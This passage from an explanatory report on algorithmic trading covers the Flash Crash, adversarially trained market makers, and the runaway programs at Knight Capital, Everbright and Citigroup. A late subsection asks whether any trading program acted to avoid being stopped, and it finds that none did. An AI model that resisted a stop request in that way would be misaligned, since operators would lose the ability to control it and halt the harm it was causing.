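Training against the full adversary cut the variation in profit nearly in half and reduced average profit by only 3%, because the market-making program learned to keep its position small. An adversary that controlled only the price trend had almost the same effect. It learned to push the price down when the program held the asset and up when the program had sold more than it owned, so any large position became expensive. An adversary that could only keep customers away didn't produce this caution. The program therefore learned to protect itself only when its opponent could exploit the particular weakness.

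This experiment shows that a program can acquire a defense that nobody wrote into it. It doesn't show market selection, because no program went bankrupt or lost capital to a better one. The researchers also chose the opponent and gave it powers over the price that no real competitor has. The last row shows that an explicit penalty can produce a similar result, so we can't tell from a program's cautious behavior whether a hostile opponent or a penalty produced it.

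Later tests found that this protection can be limited to certain markets. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a version of Spooner and Savani's method in markets where orders arrive in bursts and trades move the price. Measured by the average result in the worst 10% of sessions, it beat training under random conditions in only 9 of 19 test markets. In a thin market with rising prices, bursts of orders and strong price impact, it earned 4.5 in those sessions, while the randomly trained program lost 1.4. But in a busy market with falling prices, it earned 18.4, compared with 24.0 for random training.

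Yang and Xu explain that an adversary tends to concentrate on a few conditions that hurt the market maker most, so the market-making program gets less practice with the rest. They also trained a program with a neural network that tracks the order of recent events, against an adversary that also controlled the bursts and price impact. This program beat the earlier method in all 19 markets. The researchers chose the network, so part of this robustness came from design.

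### Does the cautious program win?

A market can select for a protected program only if that program does well against its competitors. Wang and colleagues put their adversarially trained market maker into a market with one rival at a time, including one that had learned to minimize the market maker's profit.

The rival placed its quotes an average of 1.48 from the mid-price, while the adversarially trained program placed its quotes 2.52 away. Customers mostly took the better prices, so the rival got 84% of the trades and earned 261 per session, while the adversarially trained program got 16% and earned 81. A different rival, whose only objective was its own profit, also earned more than the adversarially trained program, 275 to 193. If profits determined which programs received more capital, the adversarially trained program would have shrunk in both cases.

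The test wasn't entirely fair to the program, however, because volatility stayed constant and the program never faced the conditions it had trained for. It may also have quoted wide prices because it had trained as the only market maker, rather than to protect itself. In this simulation, a lone market maker gets nearly every order no matter how wide its quotes are, so the program's training didn't teach it that customers would leave. Its rivals had trained against it while its strategy stayed fixed. The experiment shows that robustness to bad conditions doesn't guarantee success against competitors, but it can't show which program would have lasted longer through a crisis.

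### Simulations with inheritance

In *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races*, Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero (2021) evolved trading strategies using genetic programming, which combines and mutates small programs to produce new ones. Their simulated market had 100 sellers and 50 buyers that chose prices at random within limits, plus 50 buyers whose strategies evolved over 40 generations. More profitable strategies were more likely to reproduce.

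Profits rose quickly for a few generations and then declined steadily. The evolving traders started with a rule that improved on the best available price by a tiny amount. A trader that offered a slightly larger improvement could take the deal, until another offered more. The most profitable strategy shifted the price by 2 units in the second generation and by 34 in the thirtieth. Each increase helped the trader that made it, but together the increases drove margins toward zero.

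This experiment had all the elements of selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal success, and it produced more aggressive pricing. Defensive logic had little chance to evolve because the traders were filling customers' orders and didn't hold positions that could lose value. Alexandrov and colleagues describe this as an early result from a single successful experiment.

The same researchers also modeled how a firm tunes its software. In this model, a trader runs its current strategy for a number of trades, tries a slightly altered version for the same number, and keeps whichever earned more. A firm that compared the two programs from the earlier example this way would usually replace the one that earns a steady 50 cents a day with the one that earns a dollar a day but has a hidden $5,000 loss.

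How losing traders leave the market also affects what selection favors. Dewhurst, Arnold and Van Oort (2019), in *Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets*, simulated 100 traders that couldn't learn. Each trader acted at random but had inherited tendencies, including its usual order size and how far its prices strayed from the current price. About once a day, the simulation removed some traders and replaced nearly all of them with new ones that drew their tendencies from the survivors.

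One version of the simulation removed the 10% of traders with the lowest profits. Over a simulated year, orders became smaller and prices stayed closer to the market, which the researchers interpret as greater aversion to risk. Another version picked ten traders at random and gave each a chance of survival proportional to its share of the group's profit. Under this rule, traders did not become more cautious. A mixture of the two rules did produce caution, so removing the worst performers seems to have caused it.

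Nobody designed the caution in this experiment and no trader learned it, so this is the clearest of these examples of selection for a protective trait. The rules are harder to compare, because the proportional rule often removed traders that were doing reasonably well and so selected less strongly against the worst ones. Dewhurst and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions about real markets from two simple mechanisms.

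Even removing the worst performers favors cautious programs only if the risky ones take their losses before the ranking. Suppose 50 programs earn a safe 50 cents a day, and another 50 earn $1 a day but have a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $5,000. After a year, about 11 of the risky programs will have taken that loss, so an investor who drops the ten worst performers will remove mostly risky ones. After a month of 21 trading days, only about one will have taken it, so dropping the ten worst will remove one risky program and nine safe ones.

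## What happens when many algorithms protect themselves at once?

A trading program that sells its position or stops quoting when prices fall may save its owner money. If many programs do this at once, they can drive prices much lower and leave other investors nobody to trade with. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US stock and futures prices plunged and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour.

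### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

Two US regulators, the SEC for stocks and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, published a joint staff report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account at length and tests parts of it against trading records. That account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or a little over $50,000 at the time. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall.

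At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and buy orders were getting scarcer. The company set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

Tying sales to volume is meant to stop a large seller from overwhelming the market, but volume is a poor measure of how much others want to buy. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the minute's volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, even though no new investor has arrived.

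High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, were among the first buyers. According to the joint report, they built up a position of about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini fell about 3% in those minutes. Other traders bought futures and sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the selling to the stock market.

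Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined position. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect because the traders were mostly passing the same contracts around. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

By 2:45:28, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange, CME, then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Its Stop Logic safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange stops executing trades but still lets traders add, change and cancel orders. It then reopens trading with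 an auction.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price soon began to rise. The mutual fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, finishing by about 2:51, so the amount of selling can't explain the crash by itself. The number of traders willing to buy must also have mattered.

Many individual stocks were still falling. Market makers' programs had stopped automatically because prices had moved past preset thresholds, and people at each firm had to decide whether to restart them. These people worried that their price data was wrong, that their losses would exceed the firm's limits, or that exchanges would later cancel some trades. Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads or smaller quotes, while others withdrew completely.

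With the normal quotes gone, some orders traded against "stub quotes", prices such as a penny or $100,000 that market makers posted only to meet their duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop orders, which were meant to limit their losses. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price and most stocks had recovered.

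Two weeks later, Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate for CME that the exchange's markets had functioned properly. Traders had exchanged 5.7 million June E-mini contracts on the day of the crash, 28% of them between 2 and 3 p.m. Eastern. The pause does seem to have worked, but the hot-potato trading shows that volume can be very high when hardly anyone is willing to hold what they buy.

### Did the fast traders panic?

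Kirilenko and colleagues looked at every completed E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. They identified accounts that traded actively but kept their positions small and ended the day with a position close to zero. They called the 16 most active accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. They sorted the accounts by their behavior on the three earlier days, so an account that behaved differently in the crash stayed in its group.

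The High Frequency Traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. The mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, several times what the two groups of intermediaries together would hold. Other traders bought most of the difference, possibly because they could offset it by selling shares.

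To find out whether the intermediaries behaved differently in the crash, the researchers estimated how each group's position changed from one second to the next:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + ε(t)

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, p is the price, and Δ means the change over one second. A negative δ means the group tends to shrink whatever position it has. The β terms measure how its trading moves with prices over the latest 20 seconds, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The researchers then let every coefficient take a different value during the fall, between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28.

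For High Frequency Traders, only one of the price coefficients changed significantly, and a joint test of all the changes showed no clear difference from ordinary days. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual. The Market Makers' trading pattern did change. They also waited until after the pause to sell the contracts they had bought, while the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 of theirs shortly before it.

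The fastest programs therefore seem to have acted as they did every day rather than switching into a crisis mode. They kept their positions small, which was enough to make them poor buyers for a very large seller. However, the records contain only completed trades, so a program that withdrew most of its quotes but traded normally on the rest could look unchanged.

High Frequency Traders also picked off outdated quotes in ordinary trading. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the purchases that took another trader's offer. Their share of these purchases was 58% for the last 100 contracts sold before the best offer rose, but only 15% for the first 100 at the new price. The pattern was similar on May 6, and it fits what Aquilina and colleagues found in London.

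Kirilenko and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Huang and Wang that explains why market makers keep so little capacity in reserve. Being in the market all the time is expensive, so they choose positions that suit ordinary days and are too small for a sudden rush of sellers. When the rush comes, the price has to fall until they are willing to take on more risk, so a crash can happen without any bad news.

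### The seller and the spoofer

The regulators didn't name the mutual fund company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that other outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and that it hadn't intended to disrupt the market.

Researchers disagree about how aggressively the seller's program traded. The data company Nanex argued that the program never took a standing bid and only posted offers for others to accept. If so, other traders' sell orders must have used up the bids. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which take standing bids.

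Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in arbitrage between markets made the crash worse. Normally, if E-mini futures become cheaper than the shares in the index, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares until the prices match again. This gives a futures seller access to buyers in the stock market. When arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on whoever is left in the futures market, which can be very expensive. According to an account of the same research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the stocks whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. Self-protection may have partly caused the breakdown, since an arbitrageur who distrusts one market's prices has good reason to stop trading.

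Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of spoofing. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his conduct contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash, a weaker claim than saying he caused it. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted the CFTC's allegations in a proposed settlement announced in *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). Prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other market cheats, and the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

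According to Hedgeweek's summary of the court order, Sarao's program ran for more than four hours that day and modified its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The order also found that the program's false sell orders were worth $170 million to just over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. False orders on that scale could have misled programs that predict prices from the order book.

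Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern, about five minutes before the low point in the futures market. The orders could have left the market weaker, but they weren't in the book during its steepest fall. UC Santa Cruz (2016) reported that the economist Eric Aldrich, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and a colleague at Stanford Law School studied the day's trades and concluded that Sarao was most likely not responsible for the crash. Sarao's guilty plea establishes what he did, but it can't show how much prices would have fallen without his orders.

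### Why sensible halts add up to a crash

Suppose ten market makers are each willing to buy 100 contracts at the current price and 100 more at each cent below it. An investor wants to sell 3,000 contracts. If all ten market makers keep quoting, together they buy 1,000 at each price, and the investor sells everything within three price levels.

Now suppose each firm has a halt. Four firms stop after buying at two levels, four more stop after three, and the last two stop after four.

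| Price level | Firms still quoting | Contracts bought | Contracts left to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Second | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Third | 6 | 600 | 400 |
| Fourth | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The last 200 contracts have no buyer, so they trade at a stub quote if there is one. The early halts make the price fall further, which triggers the later halts. If just one firm stopped after the second level, the last 100 contracts would sell only one cent lower, so each firm's halt makes little difference on its own.

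Each halt is also reasonable given what the firm knows. A sudden fall might be temporary, in which case buying is profitable, or it might reflect news the firm hasn't seen. The program might also be reading faulty data. A firm that waits a minute gives up some profit in the first case and may avoid ruin in the other two.

When exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the Flash Crash, they gave firms another reason to stop trading. Suppose a stock trades at $40 at 2:40 p.m., and a firm then buys 1,000 shares at $10 and quickly sells them at $30. The exchange cancels the purchase because its price was 75% below $40, but lets the sale stand because its price was only 25% below. The firm now owes 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. If the stock has returned to $40, buying them costs $10,000 more than the firm received for the sale.

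When many algorithms halt at once, most of the damage falls on others, such as the small investor whose stop order sells at a penny. That damage therefore doesn't select against trading firms whose halts hurt the market. Selection may even favor these firms, because a firm that leaves early avoids losses that the remaining firms take. The main incentive to keep trading is the profit from buying at very low prices before a recovery, but cancelling the most extreme trades reduces that profit.

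Programs that keep trading can cause the same problem. The Office of Financial Research's *Discussion Topic* (2014) explains that a severe fall in prices may reduce the number of willing buyers because traders with large losses hoard their cash. It mentions the crash of October 19, 1987, when many asset managers used portfolio insurance, programs meant to limit a portfolio's losses by selling stock index futures as prices fell. One fund can protect itself this way, but when many funds try, their sales lower prices, which triggers more selling by their programs.

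Unlike a halt by a firm, a pause by the exchange also stops the sellers. In the example, if the exchange had paused trading after the third level, all ten firms would have had time to check their data and return before anyone sold the remaining 400 contracts. Such pauses have side effects, but on May 6 a five-second pause was enough for buyers to return to the E-mini.

### Treasuries in 2014 and crypto in 2025

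Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on October 15, 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back without any obvious news. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which falls when its price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. The staffs of five US agencies investigated and found no single cause, as they reported the following year in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*.

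They did find that high-speed trading firms and banks had protected themselves in different ways. The high-speed firms kept quoting close to the market price but for smaller amounts. Banks moved their quotes further from the market price, and for a short time offered no bonds for sale on the main electronic trading platforms. Trading never stopped, and prices moved much less than in the Flash Crash. Perhaps the high-speed firms helped by reducing the size of their quotes instead of withdrawing them.

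The Bank of England's *The resilience of financial market liquidity* observed that no episode of this kind since the 2008 financial crisis had started in a market that relies mainly on dealers. That could suggest that fast electronic trading is to blame, but the Bank was not reassured about dealer markets, because corporate bond dealers, for instance, hadn't yet faced a large wave of selling from investment funds.

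In the crypto crash of October 10–11, 2025, much of the automatic selling came from the exchanges' own safeguards. Crypto traders often borrow heavily. A trader with $1,000 might borrow enough to hold a position worth $10,000, and a 10% fall in price would then wipe out the trader's $1,000. To protect itself, the exchange liquidates the position, or closes it by selling, shortly before that point. The sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next trader's liquidation.

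Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply on October 10 after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, belonging to about 1.6 million traders. Unlike the Flash Crash, this fall began with real news, but the liquidations may have made it much deeper than the news alone would have.

Some exchanges also used a second safeguard, auto-deleveraging. If an exchange can't find buyers for the liquidated positions and its reserve fund can't cover the losses, it forcibly closes profitable positions on the other side. Suppose a market maker owns $1 million of a token and has hedged by selling $1 million of futures on it. When the price falls, the futures position becomes profitable, so the exchange closes it. The market maker now holds a falling token without a hedge. Its risk rules may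 require it to sell the token and stop quoting, which weakens the market again.

Prices also diverged between exchanges, as they had in 2010. The token USDe, which is supposed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Many traders had used USDe as collateral, and Binance valued it at the price on its own platform, so they could lose their positions because of a price that existed only there. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

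### Would LLM traders stop together?

Firms that use large language models to trade might behave more alike than firms that write their own code, because many would rely on the same few models. Economists have paid most attention to herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others.

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave language models the same kind of task earlier researchers had given human traders. Each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. If the price already reflects the earlier trades, the hint is the only extra information a participant has, so copying the crowd is a mistake.

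The models wrongly followed the crowd less often than people did and relied mainly on their own hints. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But explicit guidance to maximize profit could induce the models to follow the crowd when that was the more profitable choice. The models had also picked up some human biases.

But traders can act together without herding. In the Flash Crash, market makers didn't have to copy one another's halts, because the same fall in prices crossed all their thresholds. Agents built on the same model could also react alike to the same price fall, even if none could see what the others were doing.

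Suppose ten firms each use an agent that has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a particular kind of shock. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all ten withdraw is one in ten billion. If they run the same model on the same data and always reach the same decision, it is one in ten. Each agent has a 10% chance of withdrawing in both cases, so a firm that tests only its own agent can't detect the difference.

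## Why were runaway trading programs not stopped sooner?

In the Flash Crash, market makers' programs stopped automatically when prices crossed preset thresholds. If a program has no such threshold for its own mistakes, a person has to notice the problem and stop it. In three cases that regulators investigated, this took between two and 45 minutes, and each program traded more than $1 billion of shares in the meantime.

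### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its order router cost the firm more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. It then had to stop, because any extra shares would belong to Knight.

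An old function of the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares traded and signaled the code to stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have sent child orders without end if activated.

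In 2012, Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if every server that received such orders had the new code. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, so nobody noticed.

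The first warnings were emails that an internal system began sending to a group of Knight staff at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1. They named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who did might have found the wording reassuring, since it suggested that the old function was off. Knight could have repaired the eighth server or taken it out of service before the market opened.

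When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly, while the eighth started sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Over 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

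Knight's senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up at the opening, in an account for trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a pace that would have taken the account past its limit within the first second. But the limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

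Knight's technology staff could have stopped the losses without finding the fault, by disconnecting the router from the exchanges. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The SEC criticized Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If they had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million, assuming the loss grew evenly.

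In one attempt at a repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a new fault. The new code had made the reused flag harmless, and without it, orders with that flag activated Power Peg on those seven servers too. The SEC's order doesn't specify how Knight finally stopped the router.

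One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses went outside set limits. The router had nothing similar, and no control compared the orders leaving it with the orders coming in. A price limit that might have blocked some of the child orders didn't apply, because the 212 customer orders had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

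Knight paid a $12 million penalty, much less than its trading loss. The loss left the firm with less capital than regulators require, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### A faster runaway and a slower one

Everbright Securities, a large Chinese brokerage, had a program that traded on price differences between a fund and the 180 Shanghai stocks in the fund's index. Ouyang explains in *光大乌龙指* (roughly, "Everbright's Fat Finger") that when the fund cost more than the stocks, the program bought the stocks, exchanged them for new shares in the fund and sold those at the higher price. The opportunity disappeared quickly, so the program had to buy all the stocks almost at once.

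Just after 11:05 a.m. on August 16, 2013, Everbright's order-generating software created 26,082 unintended buy orders within two seconds. Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case on internal controls from Northwest Normal University, includes the company's and the regulator's accounts of the incident. China's securities regulator, in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, put the orders at 23.4 billion yuan, of which 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) traded. The main Shanghai index rose almost 6% in two minutes. Everbright's staff cancelled the remaining orders and shut down the software at 11:07.

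Citigroup's runaway trading program in London began with a typing error on May 2, 2022. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the order system's field for the number of units instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

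Automatic blocks removed more than half of the basket. At 8:56 a.m., Citigroup's algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion, and further controls suspended most of its orders. The algorithm spread its sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. An index of European shares outside the UK still fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

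The trader had time to discover the mistake because the orders traded slowly. Less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders traded in 14 minutes, whereas about 31% of Everbright's orders traded in two minutes.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Everbright, 2013 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Old code ran on a server that had missed an update | Software generated unintended orders | Trader entered a value as a quantity |
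| Unintended trades | Positions of $6.65 billion | 7.27 billion yuan | $1.4 billion |
| Time to stop | 45 minutes | About 2 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Stopped by | Knight, by an unspecified method | Everbright's staff, as the exchange called | The trader who made the error |
| Consequences | Loss of over $460 million, $12 million penalty, merger | Penalties of 523 million yuan, four managers banned for life | Loss of $48 million, fines of £61.6 million |

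Citigroup could easily absorb its loss, but a smaller firm might not survive a similar accident. HanMag Securities, a small South Korean brokerage, failed after a burst of mistaken options trades in December 2013. Bankruptcy can therefore remove firms with poor controls, but it may select for large reserves as much as for good controls.

### Warnings that people missed or dismissed

Citigroup's trader had several chances to catch the mistake. Before sending the order, the trader checked a field that showed the number of units multiplied by their price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the $58 million sale the trader expected.

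A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and a single click overrode every warning that traders were allowed to override. One warning was about the basket's total value but gave no figure because of the missing price data. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The intended order was below the $100 million threshold for the basket warning, so a list of 711 warnings should have looked very strange. But the system let traders dismiss a long list as easily as a short one, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority criticized how easily they could click through. Requiring the trader to retype the total value might have worked better.

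Two teams should have caught the order after it left the trader's screen. The desk that normally monitored internal orders was unstaffed because of leave, so a desk that usually watched outside clients' orders had taken over its duties. Within six seconds, that desk's monitoring system showed 284 alerts about very large orders, but the desk didn't raise any of them with others. As the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause while answering clients' questions.

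The second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 9:07 on a separate system that showed the firm's market exposure. A client trade should have left Citigroup with a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead, the screen showed a fast-growing $800 million position that would gain if prices fell. The trader recognized the problem because they knew what the figure should have been. Knight's staff could also see their positions, but they had to remember the limits and couldn't tell which system was responsible.

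Even prompt detection can come too late to stop a runaway program from creating orders. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* describes dozens of alerts between 11:05 and 11:07. The exchange traced the buying to Everbright at 11:06, about a minute after it began, but the software had already created all its unintended orders.

### Who could order a stop

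At 11:07, the Shanghai Stock Exchange called Everbright's managers, including its head of compliance. Those it reached were out of the office or didn't know enough to explain what had happened. The exchange could close the whole market in an emergency, but it wasn't sure the law allowed this for one firm's mistaken orders. It also judged that the price jump had been too brief to justify a closure, which would have disrupted futures contracts expiring that day.

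Another difficulty was that each of Everbright's orders complied with the exchange's rules on price and size. To the exchange, 7 billion yuan of orders from one brokerage looked much like orders of 70,000 yuan from each of 100,000 customers. Wrong prices are easier to recognize, as with the options orders that Goldman Sachs sent by mistake four days later.

According to the company's account in Zhang, an Everbright trader noticed the abnormal trades at the same time as the exchange called. The trader cancelled orders and shut down the software while reporting to the head of the department, apparently without waiting for approval. Knight's technology staff had no comparable rule or habit. Clear authority to disconnect the router might have saved Knight many minutes, though the decision was also easier at Everbright because its program traded for the firm itself. Knight's router handled customers'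 orders, so disconnecting it would have interrupted their business.

### Limits and switches that failed

Before trading began, Everbright's staff had set a limit of 80 million yuan for the day, but the software that sent orders to the exchange didn't properly check the available funds for this type of order. The unintended orders came to almost 300 times the limit. The software created them in two seconds, so a person would have been too slow even with a perfect off switch, and only an automatic check could have prevented most of the damage.

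Everbright's trading system had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days, Chen (2013) reported in *Error costs Everbright millions*. The regulator found that Everbright hadn't tested it enough and had never brought the department that ran it under the company's internal risk controls. It's unclear how easily the system could be turned off. The company described an orderly shutdown, but Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests that staff had to cut the power. Both accounts may be true if staff shut down the software and then pulled the plugs to be sure.

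At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the order. The algorithm could keep selling for up to three and a half minutes between the first sign of trouble and the cancellation.

Citigroup's London desk also lacked a block on baskets whose total value was too large. Its New York counterpart had used one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the accident. Another control paused trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% when the pandemic made prices more volatile in March 2020, and didn't review it for two years. Merrill Lynch also set limits so high that they didn't work, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016).

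A successful safeguard doesn't necessarily spread even within one firm. Rival firms keep their code secret, but Citigroup's London desk could have copied the New York desk's block at any time and went nine years without doing so. Knight likewise never extended its automatic shutdowns to its router. Selection between firms therefore has to act on a mixture of protected and unprotected systems.

Testing each part separately can also miss such gaps. The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems one by one but didn't test how an order passed through all of them. In its review before the accident, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

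### Fear of being left with a position

An operator may hesitate to stop a program if this would leave the firm holding a risky position, but regulators didn't identify this fear as a cause of delay in any of the three cases. It would also have been a poor reason to wait, because the programs were adding to the unwanted positions. At Knight, each minute of delay added about $150 million to the positions the firm had to get rid of.

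The fear had more influence after the program was stopped. Everbright now owned billions of yuan of shares that it hadn't meant to buy, and Chinese rules generally prevented investors from selling shares on the day they bought them. The department's own rules required hedging after a system fault, so staff began selling stock index futures, a position that would gain if share prices fell. Over lunch, senior managers decided to keep selling futures and to exchange some of the shares for fund shares, which the firm could sell the same day.

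Everbright didn't announce its error until after 2:19 p.m. Until then, investors who had bought during the morning's rise didn't know that a malfunction had caused it. The regulator ruled that the afternoon trades were insider trading, and CNN Money's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) put the profit made before the announcement at 87.2 million yuan. The authorities confiscated this profit and fined the firm five times as much. Asian Legal Business reported that Yang Jianbo, who had run the trading unit, challenged his punishment in court and lost.

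Everbright stopped its program quickly, then protected its own money at other investors' expense. Its managers received lifetime bans for what they did after the program stopped, and a faster off switch wouldn't have prevented those actions.

### Did any program avoid being stopped?

None of the regulators' accounts describes a program acting to avoid a stop. Knight's router kept trading because it had lost the counter that tracked when an order was complete. Everbright's software created unintended orders and failed to check them against the limit. Citigroup's algorithm worked as designed on an order that the trader hadn't meant to place. These errors are enough to explain why the programs kept trading, without assuming that any of them could detect or interfere with a stop request.

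According to the SEC, Knight's staff spent at least part of the 45 minutes trying to repair the router rather than shut it down, so the length of that period doesn't measure disobedience in Carey and Everitt's sense. Citigroup's failed cancellations are closer to disobedience, because the trader was clearly trying to stop the order. But the trader succeeded by trying again, which suggests a problem with the controls or how the trader used them.

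The technical evidence from Everbright is less reliable. According to press reports reproduced by Zhang, investigators found that the firm's programmers had changed the order software four times between the evening of the accident and early the next morning, and suspected them of trying to shift the blame to the company that had supplied part of the system.

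## Does competition weaken the controls that stop a program?

The gaps in the controls at Knight and Everbright look mostly like oversights. Other firms have removed controls on purpose, because checking every order to catch a rare bad one slows trading. The futures broker MF Global removed trade limits to speed up its trading, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's newsletter *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). In February 2008, a rogue trader placed trades outside business hours from a terminal reserved for major customers, and the firm lost $141.5 million.

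By then, a growing number of trading firms were bypassing their brokers' checks altogether.

### Trading without the broker's checks

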